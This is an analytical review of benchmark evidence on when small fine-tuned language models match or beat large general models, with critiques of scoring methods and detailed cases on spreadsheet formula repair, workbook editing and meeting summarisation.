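The efficiency score rescales each of its four terms so that the best of the 16 models gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Three of the terms reward a model for being fast or compact, and coming last on any one of them reduces the whole score to zero. Qwen2.5-72B therefore scores zero on all five tasks, including two on which it was the most accurate model. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-1.5B gets the top score of 0.66 with 58 per cent of the problems right, while Llama-3.1-70B scores 0.07 with 92 per cent right. At least one score also doesn't match the formula, since Qwen2.5-32B has a zero on passage questions, where its figures should give about 0.3. The main finding, that models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters are the most efficient on every task,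 follows largely from the design of the score. A software maker would do better to set a minimum accuracy and then choose the cheapest model that reaches it.

Everyday office work is closer to what application functions do. *Sustainability via LLM Right-sizing* (Haase, Mendling and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 general models on ten office tasks, such as turning jumbled notes into minutes, extracting deadlines from a long email and outlining a project proposal. Each model tried each task once, and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general model, scored the results from 1 to 10. Its own results had the highest average, 9.62. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 8.98, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 8.75, slightly ahead of a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. The choice of task explained 42 per cent of the variation in scores, and the choice of model explained 26 per cent.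 Planning tasks scored lower than condensing or rewriting text, although summarising one long, dense document also scored poorly.

These marks are weak evidence. GPT-4o, which scored highest, was also the judge. Haase and colleagues had used two other models as judges and found no sign that GPT-4o favoured itself, but the three judges agreed so poorly that the main results rest on GPT-4o's marks alone. Nobody checked whether an office worker would have accepted an output marked 8.75 and rejected one marked 8.2. Any support the results give is for small general models, since the test included no narrow ones.

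### Small models fine-tuned for one task

In relation extraction, a model is given a sentence and two names in it, and chooses a label for the relation between them from a fixed list, such as "educatedAt" for a pupil and a school. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Despina Christou and Grigorios Tsoumakas fine-tuned five general models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters for this task. They made 30 versions, which differed in the mix of training texts and in whether the prompts included two solved examples. The test covered seven datasets of general text and two of literary text. Its main measure was F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses relations or reports wrong ones.

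| Model | Parameters | General text | Literary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 125 million | 0.826 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | 0.5 billion | 0.828 | 0.799 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 3 billion | 0.844 | 0.828 |
| GPT-5.4, instruction only | Not published | 0.693 | 0.578 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, instruction only | Not published | 0.662 | 0.530 |

The Qwen and Llama rows each combine two versions, one for each kind of text. Both received two solved examples with every request, an advantage the large models did not have. A Llama version trained and tested without examples still scored 0.821 on general text. RoBERTa, an older kind of model that assigns labels and cannot write text, did about as well as Qwen, so the lead over the large models came from training on the task. Within the Qwen family, increasing model size from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters made no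 difference on general text. Training a single Llama version on both kinds of text lowered the scores only slightly, to 0.827 and 0.825.

The fine-tuned models also did better with shorter prompts: leaving out the list of permitted labels raised their scores by 3.2 points on average.

Some of the datasets are easier than they seem. In one, the types of the two names (person, place or organisation) determine the relation, so a lookup table scores a perfect 1. GPT-4o labelled one of the two literary datasets, and the small models' lead was widest there, at about 0.75 to 0.33. On the other, which people labelled, the lead was 0.92 to 0.83. Almost a quarter of that dataset's test examples also occur in its training data, but removing them lowered both scores by only about a point. Christou and Tsoumakas trained each version once and treat differences of less than three points as suggestive only.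 Two of the 30 versions failed when the prompt contained no examples. One wrote out its reasoning instead of a label and scored zero, and the other used labels from the wrong dataset.

In *Emissions and Performance Trade-off Between Small and Large Language Models*, Garg, Gaba and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about three models of at most 250 million parameters for each of six tasks. They compared these with Mistral 7B, Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) and DeepSeek R1 (671 billion).

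| Task | Measure | Best small model | Best large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this business review favourable? | Accuracy | 96% | 94% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Accuracy | 88% | 80% |
| Describing what a piece of code does | Word overlap with a reference (BLEU) | 25.6 | 18.8 |
| Writing a short story | Similarity to a reference (BERTScore) | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Correct answers, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano | 47% | 69% |
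| Writing Python functions | Correct at first attempt | 13% | 66% |

Garg and colleagues count the first four tasks as successes. The first two are, at least against the models in this comparison. The third is less certain because BLEU rewards matching the reference's wording, and a fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of descriptions in that style. The story result shows very little because BERTScore compares the meanings of words in the two texts, and fluent stories on the same prompt tend to score alike whether they are good or dull. A model with 82 million parameters comes within 0.01 of DeepSeek R1 on this measure, and no human reader judged the stories.

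Several of the large models' scores are also suspiciously low. Mistral 7B got only 68 per cent of the business reviews right, although a Mistral 7B model scored 85 per cent on film reviews in the tests by Cao and colleagues, and the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 92 per cent without fine-tuning. Poor prompts, or a program that misread the answers, could explain the difference.

The paper's best-known figure is that small models emitted up to 13,000 times less carbon dioxide per query than large ones. Garg and colleagues measured the small models' emissions with tracking software but estimated the large models' emissions. They took an old estimate of 4.32 grams per GPT-3 query, assumed that a query had 100 tokens, and scaled the result by each model's active parameters and an assumed number of tokens per task. The software readings are also erratic, with one sentiment model apparently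 emitting nearly 90 times as much as another of similar size.

The broadest test of fine-tuning is *LoRA Land* (2024), by Predibase, a company that sold fine-tuning services. Predibase trained adapters for ten base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on each of 31 tasks, making 310 narrow models. Of these, 224 scored higher than GPT-4. The best narrow model for each task scored 0.756 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.661 for GPT-4. This comparison favors the narrow models because the best ones were chosen using the test results. All 310 averaged 0.688, a lead of 0.027 over GPT-4. Narrow models with about 7 billion parameters beat those with about 2 billion on 29 of the 31 tasks.

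### Prompts, examples and weak opponents

A comparison can favour a narrow model only because the general one had a poor prompt. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) warn in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that researchers who promote a model usually choose its competitors, rerun them under their own conditions and decide which tests to report. They cite a review of 76 papers, each claiming that machine learning solved a class of equations faster than standard methods. In 60 of them, the researchers understated how well the standard methods worked.

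Predibase used the same plain prompts for every model, with one solved example at most, which kept the tests uniform but limited GPT-4's performance. On grade-school arithmetic, GPT-4 scored 37 per cent and the best narrow model scored 57 per cent. In later tests by Cao and colleagues, an untuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 58 per cent on the same collection of problems. GPT-4 could score higher than 37 per cent when it had room to work through a problem, so the narrow model won because of the prompt.

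In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the list of labels but no examples, and ran at their default reasoning settings, which for GPT-5.4 meant no reasoning. Their answers had to match labels such as "org:top_members/employees" exactly. On literary text, 13 per cent of GPT-5.4's answers were not on the list, an error that software can prevent by restricting the output. Christou and Tsoumakas acknowledge these limits and do not claim that small models are inherently better. Both large models also now have successors. With examples and restricted output, a current general model would probably close part of the gap, but nobody has shown that it would close all 13 to 15 points on general text.

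How much prompting can achieve became clear in medicine. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, set GPT-4 against Med-PaLM 2, a large Google model with further training on medical questions. Their method, Medprompt, has three parts:

1. For each exam question, a program finds similar questions in a training set and puts them into the prompt with their answers.
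2. GPT-4 has already written out the reasoning that leads to each of those answers, and the prompt includes this too.
3. The program asks the question several times with the answer options in a different order, and takes the most common answer.

GPT-4 then led on all nine medical datasets. It scored above 90 per cent on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, making 27 per cent fewer errors than the best specialised model. Nori and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end. GPT-4 did slightly better on that part than on the rest, so they had not simply fitted the prompt to the test.

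Medprompt uses the same solved task examples that a developer would use for fine-tuning, but puts them in the prompt instead of the weights. A software maker with a few thousand examples can therefore either retrieve them for each prompt or fine-tune a model on them. Retrieval needs no training and works with any new model as soon as it is released, but it lengthens every prompt and, in Medprompt's case, multiplies the number of calls. Fine-tuning shifts the extra computation to training, before the model is used. Most published comparisons do not give both models the same examples, as a fair test would.

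### A specialised field is not a single task

Models trained for a whole profession have a worse record than models trained for one task. The best-known example is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg trained on a mixture of financial and general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with GPT-4 and with small models fine-tuned for individual tasks. The scores below are F1 or accuracy, out of 100, and GPT-4's scores are from its best prompt in each case.

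| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in financial news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in loan and other agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Relations in company filings | 46.9 | – | 56.3 |
| Calculations from reports, in conversation | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat the financial model on everything except finding names, but the small models beat GPT-4 on three of the five tasks, by 9 to 26 points. Giving GPT-4 twenty examples raised its score on finding names from 36.1 to 56.7, still far behind the narrow model. That model was a conditional random field, a statistical method that predates large language models.

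On a related set of single questions about financial reports, GPT-4 scored 68.8 when given only an instruction, about the same as the specialised system's 68.9. Prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score to 78.0, still below the human experts' 91.2.

BloombergGPT probably lost to GPT-4 because GPT-4 was newer and, as Li and colleagues suggest, larger. Later medical tests separate the effect of special training from that of the base model more clearly. According to *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training improved MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B by about 17 and 20 per cent over the general models they started from. But Qwen3-8B, a newer general model with no medical training, had the highest average in the same comparison. *Medmarks* (2026) also reports that medical versions generally beat their base models. One of them scored slightly lower than the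 newer general model Qwen3 30B-A3B on questions with checkable answers (0.552 against 0.559), but higher on open-ended questions (0.476 against 0.413).

Not every test shows a clear gain from specialization. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests models on appraising scientific articles, compared general models with their medical versions and found a statistically significant difference in only one pair.

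Specialised models do better on recall than on judgement. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), Google's MedGemma averaged 78.5 per cent, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.2 per cent. It scored 82 per cent on treatment plans and 88 per cent on sequences of linked questions, compared with about 96 per cent for the best general models. The gap is wider in *LiveMedBench* (2026), which tests 38 models on cases chosen to exclude material from their training. The general model GPT-5.2 led with 39.2 per cent, well ahead of any medical model. The paper describes the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma as efficient because its 5.9 per cent nearly equals the 6.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Qwen3-14B, a general model half MedGemma's size, scored 15.4 per cent on the same cases.

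For a software maker, the relevant comparison is therefore with the best small general model now on sale, which may be a generation newer than the one the narrow model was built on. If fine-tuning gains 20 per cent and the next generation of general models gains as much, the advantage disappears unless the developer repeats the fine-tuning on the new base. The developer can reuse the training examples if it has kept them.

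### Inputs unlike the training data

Nearly all the narrow models above were tested on data from the same collection as their training data. Li and colleagues' results on the name-finding task in finance show how much this can matter. The narrow model scored 82.7 after training on agreements similar to those in the test, 26 points above GPT-4 with 20 examples. The same method, trained instead on a standard collection of general text, scored 17.2, which was 19 points below GPT-4 with an instruction alone.

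The same problem is milder in medical imaging. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) reports that specialised models often performed better on the kinds of image they had trained on, while general models did better on rare kinds. Researchers at UNESCO and University College London also found that narrow language models lose quality on unfamiliar data. Christou and Tsoumakas did not test their general-text models on literature or their literature models on general text, so their results do not show how quickly accuracy falls on unfamiliar text.

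A general model can also have an unfair advantage, because the text it learned from may include public test questions. Testing on a company's recent, private requests avoids both problems. Training on the older requests and testing on the newer ones is closer to real use than splitting them at random, because the test then includes whatever has changed in the meantime.

### Features of a task that predict the result

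Small fine-tuned models do well when the input contains the information they need and the answer is a label, a name or a short text in a fixed form. The first condition is the best guide to how well they will perform. In *LoRA Land*, their largest leads were on tasks that met both conditions.

| Task in *LoRA Land* | Best narrow model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets about Covid-19 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
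| Topics of Reuters news articles | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Types of legal clause | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Turning a question into a database query | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Exam questions across many subjects | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.43 | 0.83 |

GPT-4 could presumably interpret the Reuters articles, but it lacked the agency's own system of topic labels, which a model can learn efficiently from examples. Many application functions depend on similar conventions, such as a company's list of complaint categories. A better prompt can teach a general model some of these conventions, so the narrow models' leads would shrink somewhat in a fairer test.

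The narrow models lost most heavily on tasks that need knowledge from outside the input or many steps that depend on one another, such as exam questions and Python coding. The much smaller models that Garg and colleagues tested also failed on reasoning and Python. More parameters help, but in 2024 even fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters reached only about half of GPT-4's score on code.

Predibase also looked for features that a developer could measure before training anything. The number of training examples, which ranged from 635 to 560,000, had no significant correlation with the result. Predibase suggests that more examples add little once there are enough, but every model trained for the same number of steps, which may have hidden some of the benefit. On tasks with longer and more varied outputs, the narrow models tended to have a larger lead over GPT-4 but lower scores themselves.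 Predictions of the lead improved when they included the base model's score before fine-tuning, which a developer can measure in an afternoon. The typical error in these predictions was still 0.085, almost as large as the average lead of 0.095, so they are too imprecise to show which model would do better when the two are close.

In Christou and Tsoumakas's relation extraction comparison, the number of possible labels ranged from 4 to 268 and had almost no correlation with the main F1 score, which depends mostly on common labels. When they gave every label equal weight, scores tended to be lower on datasets with more labels (a correlation of −0.52), because many of the labels were rare. A narrow model that sorts complaints into 200 categories could therefore have a good overall score and still misclassify most of the unusual complaints, which may be the ones a company most needs to notice.

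By these criteria, a narrow model suits complaint sorting, but it is less clear whether one suits formula repair. Formula repair resembles the database query task, on which the best narrow model equalled GPT-4. But Predibase scored those queries by their overlap with a reference text and did not run them. By that measure, a formula with one wrong cell reference would score almost as well as the correct one.

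## Tests on spreadsheet work and meeting summaries

In *FLAME*, Joshi, Ebenezer and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) trained an early narrow model for tasks including formula repair. The model has 60 million parameters, and its training data consisted only of Excel formulas. They reasoned that repairing a formula involves no conversation, so most of a large model's abilities go unused. FLAME is less than a hundredth the size of an 8-billion-parameter model and can run on an ordinary processor.

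### FLAME, a model for formulas

The researchers began with 927 million formulas from 1.8 million public workbooks. Most were near-copies, because people fill a formula down a column and only the cell references change. They reduced each formula to a sketch, in which `=SUM(A1:A10)` becomes `=SUM(cell:cell)`, and kept one formula per sketch in each workbook, which left 6.1 million. Removing duplicates across the whole collection instead left only 591,000, and a model trained on that set did worse on every test.

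FLAME also has its own tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens. An ordinary tokenizer merges characters that often appear together. On this collection, it merged SUM and the opening bracket after it into a single token, which is awkward for a model that has to add or move brackets. FLAME's tokenizer keeps punctuation, spaces, digits and the names of built-in functions separate, and merges characters only in the remaining text, such as sheet names.

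During training, the model had to restore formulas that the researchers had damaged, either by hiding whole Excel tokens or by introducing one of 17 kinds of mistake that users make, such as giving a function the wrong number of arguments. To measure the effect of each design choice, the researchers added the choices one at a time to a standard model of the same design. Given the first 90 per cent of a formula, the standard model completed 22 per cent of formulas exactly. Hiding whole tokens raised this to 51 per cent, training on user mistakes did not change it, and the tokenizer raised it to 70 per cent. The tokenizer raised the repair rate only from 75 to 76 per cent.

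The main test used 273 formulas from Excel help forums. The larger models in the comparison were two versions of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code at the time.

| Model | Parameters | Repaired at first suggestion | Repaired within five suggestions | Last tenth completed within five suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 60 million | 76% | 89% | 70% |
| CodeT5 | 220 million | 70% | 84% | 27% |
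| Codex Cushman | 12 billion | 79% | 88% | 61% |
| Codex Davinci | 175 billion | 76% | 89% | 64% |

For repair, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned every model except Davinci, which received three solved examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned Cushman did slightly better than FLAME on the first suggestion, so size still helped a little. For completion, they fine-tuned only CodeT5. When given just the first half of a formula, no model completed more than 6 per cent exactly, because the rest depended on what the user wanted to calculate. These 2023 results do not show whether FLAME would match a small general model sold today.

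One of the paper's examples shows why repair suits such a small model. A user has typed:

`=IF(ISERROR(G6*1.2,""))`

ISERROR accepts one argument and here has two, while IF has only one. Moving a bracket corrects both:

`=IF(ISERROR(G6*1.2),"")`

This repair can be worked out from the formula alone. Excel accepts the repaired formula, but it displays FALSE whenever the multiplication succeeds because it doesn't specify what to show in that case. The user probably wanted the product, or a blank if there was an error, which `=IFERROR(G6*1.2,"")` would give. The test accepts only an exact match with the reference repair, so it would mark this more useful formula wrong. Working out what the user intended may require the surrounding cells or an explanation in words, and FLAME was trained on neither.

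### Tables and single edits

Other developers have trained models on tables in general. *Table-GPT* (2023) describes GPT models trained further on many kinds of tasks made from real tables. These models did better than GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, even on kinds of table tasks that were not in the training. *TableGPT2* (2024) started from Alibaba's Qwen and added an encoder that processes the table before the language model does. Both are narrower than their base models but much broader than FLAME. Table-GPT's gains came from narrowing a large model, so they are not evidence that a small one would be enough.

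Unlike a single table, a workbook can contain several sheets, linked formulas, comments and formatting. *SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, is the best-known test of editing workbooks and contains 912 requests collected from Excel forums. In one, a user wants to extract part of the text from each cell of a column in a table with missing headers. Most requests come with about three workbooks that contain different data, so a model cannot succeed by typing in the answer for one of them. The tester runs the model's solution on each workbook and compares the result with the correct one.

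The models tested in *SpreadsheetBench* (2024) scored between 0.05 and 23.65 per cent. They included general models, models for questions about tables and models made for spreadsheets. By October 2025, Shortcut (2025), a company that sells a spreadsheet agent, led with 59.25 per cent. The top score on the full test is now 70.48 per cent.

Two groups have trained narrow models for this work, both starting from the same 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. In *Spreadsheet-RL*, Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. They took problems from an Excel forum and had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, produce the finished workbooks from solutions suggested in the discussion. The small model then practised in Excel and earned a reward only if every target cell was right. In *SheetAlign*,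 Wang, Gan and Qi (2026) used some of the same tasks but gave partial credit for each correct edit. They also trained a second version of the model to review finished programs.

The scores below are the percentage of test workbooks that each system edited correctly, as compiled by Wang and colleagues.

| System | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking alone | Small general | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-32B alone | Larger general | 17.6 |
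| OpenAI o3 | Large general | 23.3 |
| Spreadsheet-RL | Narrow, 4 billion parameters | 23.4 |
| TabClaw, an agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 | Large general | 28.8 |
| SheetAlign without training | Small general, 4 billion parameters | 29.2 |
| SheetAlign complete | Narrow, 4 billion parameters | 32.8 |
| Copilot Agent Mode | Microsoft product | 57.7 |
| Gemini in Google Sheets | Google product | 70.5 |

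A trained 4-billion-parameter model now does better than the best model of 2024, but it solves less than half as many cases as the leading product. Narrow training accounts for little of its score. In SheetAlign, the small general model first fills in a short form stating which cells to change, which to read and what to do with them. The software then shows it those parts of the workbook, along with instructions for the programming functions it needs. If the program fails, the model gets an error report and up to two chances to correct it. These aids raised the score from 13.5 to 29.2 per cent. Training added 1.2 points. A further 2.4 points came from generating four solutions, choosing one on which at least two agreed, and then doing a final review.

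Training contributed more in Spreadsheet-RL, though still less than the software. Chi and colleagues raised the untrained model's score from 12.0 to 19.3 per cent by giving it spreadsheet tools and rules for using them, and training added another 4.1 points. The training problems and the test both came from Excel forums, so the gain might be smaller on a company's own workbooks. On a second test with tasks from fields such as finance and human resources, the complete system scored 17.2 per cent, up from 8.4.

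Software also helps large general models. *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5, combined with a calculation engine from Sigurðarson's company, scored 91.25 per cent on a checked subset of 400 SpreadsheetBench tasks. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* reports a slightly higher score for another product that runs on general models. Of the 11 genuine failures the company examined, 7 were solved in at least half of ten repeat runs with Claude Opus 4.7. Many of the remaining errors on such tasks are therefore lapses that another attempt may avoid, such as a missing dollar sign in a cell reference.

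### Requests that involve a whole workbook

The original requests usually concern one operation in a small workbook. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 321 tasks from business and finance, with an average of 11.8 sheets and 594 cells to change per task. The tasks involve filling in templates, building financial models, finding errors and drawing charts. Except for charting tasks, a task counts as solved only if every cell in the finished workbook is correct, including those that should not have changed.

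Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the eight general-purpose models tested, with 34.9 per cent overall. On financial modelling tasks, it got 90 per cent of the target cells right but completed only 34 per cent of the tasks. Finding and correcting errors was harder, with 12 per cent of tasks solved, because the instructions did not specify where the errors were or what kind to look for. The most common causes of failure were inspecting too little of the workbook and changing the wrong cells, and better formula writing alone would not fix either problem.

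Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests newer language models on similar work. It covers complete financial models that take an expert at least five hours to build. In half of the test, the language model fills in a template, and the evaluators compare its cells with the correct ones. In the other half, it starts from an empty workbook and receives partial credit for its numbers, formulas and presentation. These are the results as of October 20, 2026.

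| Model | Type | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Flagship | 76.7% | $15.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Flagship | 71.7% | $5.83 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Small general | 68.5% | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Small general | 59.0% | $1.15 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash Fin | Apparently a finance version | 36.8% | $0.18 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | Small general | 25.0% | $0.18 |

GPT-6 Luna came within about 8 points of the leader at less than a hundredth of the cost. The finance version of Ling scored 12 points higher than the ordinary version, but it used almost twice as many tokens, and Vals AI does not explain how it was trained. A better small general model made far more difference than this specialisation.

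Long calculations lowered every leading model's score. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87 per cent on summaries of company data but 70 per cent on company valuations and on buyout models, in which each step depends on earlier ones. In workbooks built from scratch, it passed 89 per cent of the checks on formulas but only 64 per cent of those on numbers. Vals AI attributes the difference to errors that spread, because a formula can refer to the right cell and still give a wrong result if that cell contains a wrong value. *Back to the Future* (2026) similarly found that scores in a test of workbook creation collapsed on tasks with five or more transformations, though most tasks in its collection needed only one or two.

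*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests a separate skill, answering questions about an existing workbook. Professionals in 13 fields wrote its 70 requests about complete files. Garre, Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data and tests for AI models. Each answer has to meet every item on an expert's checklist, which often requires a complete list with nothing extra. Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 38.3 per cent of attempts. The full score table on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page gives GPT-6 Luna 14.9 per cent. Both figures probably understate how well the models do on ordinary requests, because the professionals started from work that AI models had already failed to do for them.

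One of these requests shows how much a short question can involve. A property manager wants a forecast of rents that includes a table of "tenancies with discounts ending or actionable breaks". A break is a right to end a lease early. A model has to:

1. find the tenancies whose discounts are due to end;
2. find the break clauses, which are on another sheet;
3. leave out breaks that nobody can use any longer because the deadline for giving notice has passed;
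4. include a tenancy that a filter hides from view;
5. take account of concessions and special cases recorded in cell comments;
6. give the rental values in US dollars.

Nine tenancies belonged in the table. The general model Muse Spark 1.3 listed the six with discounts ending and gave their values correctly in dollars, but it missed the three that qualified only because of a lease break. Each step is easy once someone has pointed it out, but discovering that it is necessary is hard. The next workbook may record its exceptions by colour, in a pasted diagram or under an unfamiliar heading. FLAME could help only after another model had decided what to calculate. Examples from other workbooks could teach a narrow model to check comments and hidden rows, but not which rule matters in this workbook.

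### The three parts of a meeting function

A meeting function first transcribes the recording, normally with a speech-recognition model, which developers can score by counting wrong words. A language model then uses the transcript to write a summary, and it may also extract action items, which state who agreed to do what and by when. An evaluator can compare the action items with a correct list. Summaries are harder to score this way because two good summaries of the same meeting may have few sentences in common.

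Zoom, the video-call company, built a narrow model for meeting summaries in 2023. *Team Zoom @ AutoMin 2023* (Schneider and Turchi, 2023) describes software that divided a long meeting into segments by content and a model that summarised the topics and next steps. The training data included examples generated by large language models. The narrow model performed about as well as a large language model at a fraction of the cost. *Building Real-World Meeting Summarization Systems using Large Language Models* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of general models without further training at Dialpad, which sells business phone and meeting software. Most of the commercial models were better, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 could come close. Small general models were therefore already an alternative to narrow ones for meeting summaries.

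### Tiny Titans

Dialpad's next study compared the two approaches directly. In *Tiny Titans*, Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned FLAN-T5-Large, a Google model with 780 million parameters, on 1,360 examples from Dialpad customers' business conversations. They separately fine-tuned it on 486 examples from a public collection of much longer meetings. Each example included an instruction to write a long, medium or short summary.

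The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 100. The conversations averaged 620 words, and the long meetings averaged 9,461.

| Model | Preparation | Short conversations | Long meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Large, 780 million | Fine-tuned | 56.1 | 34.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Fine-tuned | 57.1 | 42.8 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Fine-tuned | 58.9 | 43.9 |
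| Llama 2, 7 billion | Instruction only | 47.4 | 35.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Instruction only | 49.6 | 38.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Instruction only | 52.0 | 40.7 |

On short conversations, fine-tuning mattered more than size. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama raised its score by almost 10 points, but Llama still finished only one point ahead of the fine-tuned FLAN-T5. On one NVIDIA L4, a modest data-centre chip, FLAN-T5 took 4.2 seconds per transcript and Llama took 15. A smaller FLAN-T5, with 80 million parameters, scored only 21.2 even after fine-tuning.

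FLAN-T5-Large lost its advantage on long meetings. Fu and colleagues limited its input to 2,048 tokens, so it received only about the first sixth of an average transcript. In the standard meeting, it would miss everything after the first 12 minutes. The Llama models could process about twice as much text, so their lead on long meetings cannot be attributed to size alone.

Current small models accept much longer inputs, such as the 15,000-token prompts in Manohararajah and Thangarasa's tests. Software can also divide a transcript into segments, as Zoom did, but it then has to combine the partial summaries and may miss connections between distant parts of the meeting. If someone proposes a date at the start and the group rejects it 40 minutes later, the first segment alone is misleading.

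### What word overlap rewards

ROUGE-1 combines the share of a summary's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary. Suppose the reference is "The team agreed to delay the launch until May." A summary with the wrong month, "The team agreed to delay the launch until March," shares eight of its nine words with the reference and scores 89. "Launch postponed to May" is correct but shares only three words with the reference and scores 46.

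As in Garg and colleagues' test on describing code, this scoring favours a model that has learned the style of the references. In *Tiny Titans*, GPT-4 wrote the references for both training and testing, so the fine-tuned models could learn its usual length, order and phrasing, while GPT-3.5 and Mixtral saw no examples. The measure is reasonable for Fu and colleagues' purpose, which was to imitate GPT-4 cheaply. But it cannot show whether the imitation is more accurate than a summary written in another style, or whether GPT-4's own summaries were right.

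Dialpad staff with training in linguistics also rated some of the summaries from 1 to 5, and their ratings give a different picture.

| Model | Factual consistency, short | Coherence, short | Factual consistency, long | Coherence, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Large, fine-tuned | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction only | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, instruction only | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

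On short conversations, FLAN-T5 scored more than 6 ROUGE points higher than GPT-3.5, and raters found its summaries more coherent but no more accurate. On long meetings, FLAN-T5 and the untuned Llama were less than 2 ROUGE points apart, but the raters judged Llama clearly better. A software maker that relied on ROUGE, which measures word overlap, would have overestimated the narrow model in both cases.

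Human preference also has biases. *SpreadsheetArena* (2026) collected 4,357 votes from people who compared pairs of workbooks without knowing which models had made them. It examined how far visible features explained the votes, and used experts to judge whether financial workbooks followed professional conventions. Meeting summaries have the same problem, because a reader who did not attend may prefer a fluent summary without noticing that it leaves out a decision.

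### Checking the facts in a summary

Fact-based scoring depends less on wording. An evaluator splits the summary into separate claims, checks each against a list of what was said, and then notes anything on the list that the summary left out. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) applied this method with automated evaluators and counted the problems by type.

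| Problem | Number |
|---|---|
| Claim not supported by the reference facts | 5,619 |
| Fabricated fact | 3,224 |
| Other factual error | 537 |
| Changed certainty, such as a possibility stated as a decision | 131 |
| Contradiction of the reference facts | 114 |
| Changed nature of a statement | 113 |
| Fact missing from the summary | 2,200 |

The first two types make up 91 per cent of the inaccurate claims, while direct contradictions account for about 1 per cent. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, because the reference list can be incomplete. Searching a summary for contradictions would catch very few of its faults. An evaluator also has to look for additions and omissions, and finding omissions requires more than reading the summary.

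Summaries of conversations can contain some errors that summaries of ordinary documents do not. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) distinguishes missed contributions, statements credited to the wrong speaker, distorted viewpoints and events in the wrong order, and tests whether language models can detect them. GPT-5 did well on missed contributions and distorted viewpoints, but Qwen2.5-32B was close to guessing on most types. A company that replaces a large model with a small one to write summaries may therefore still need a large model, or people, to check a sample of them.

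Large models make factual errors too. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives examples from summaries of a research paper. A GPT model's summary reversed a finding about which system came closest to human writers, and Claude's named the wrong statistical measure. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) looked for similar failures in assistants that answer questions about meetings. It used the results of earlier questions to choose new ones, and produced 3,009 labelled question–answer pairs from 20 transcripts. Because the method searches for failures, the proportion it finds does not measure how often they occur in normal use.

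In *TofuEval* (2024), meeting summaries by the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna covered the requested topics almost as completely as those by GPT-3.5, scoring 0.72 against 0.74, but averaged 72 words instead of 53. Longer summaries take more time to read, which offsets part of the saving from a smaller model. Fine-tuning on short examples could shorten them, but the developer would have to check that they still contained the important facts.

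*Tiny Titans* remains the clearest test of narrow and general models on meeting summaries, but its general models date from 2023. An updated test would compare a small fine-tuned model that can process a whole transcript, a small general model with the fine-tuning examples in its prompt, and a flagship model. People who know what happened in the meetings would then check what each summary added or left out.

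### Dividing the work between models

In spreadsheets, a narrow model can replace a general one for repairing formulas, completing nearly finished ones and, with good supporting software, making some single edits. Deciding which sheets matter, tracing an unknown error and interpreting a vague request still require a general model. The supporting software can reject a formula that Excel cannot calculate and pass it to a larger model, but has more difficulty detecting a valid formula that adds up the wrong column.

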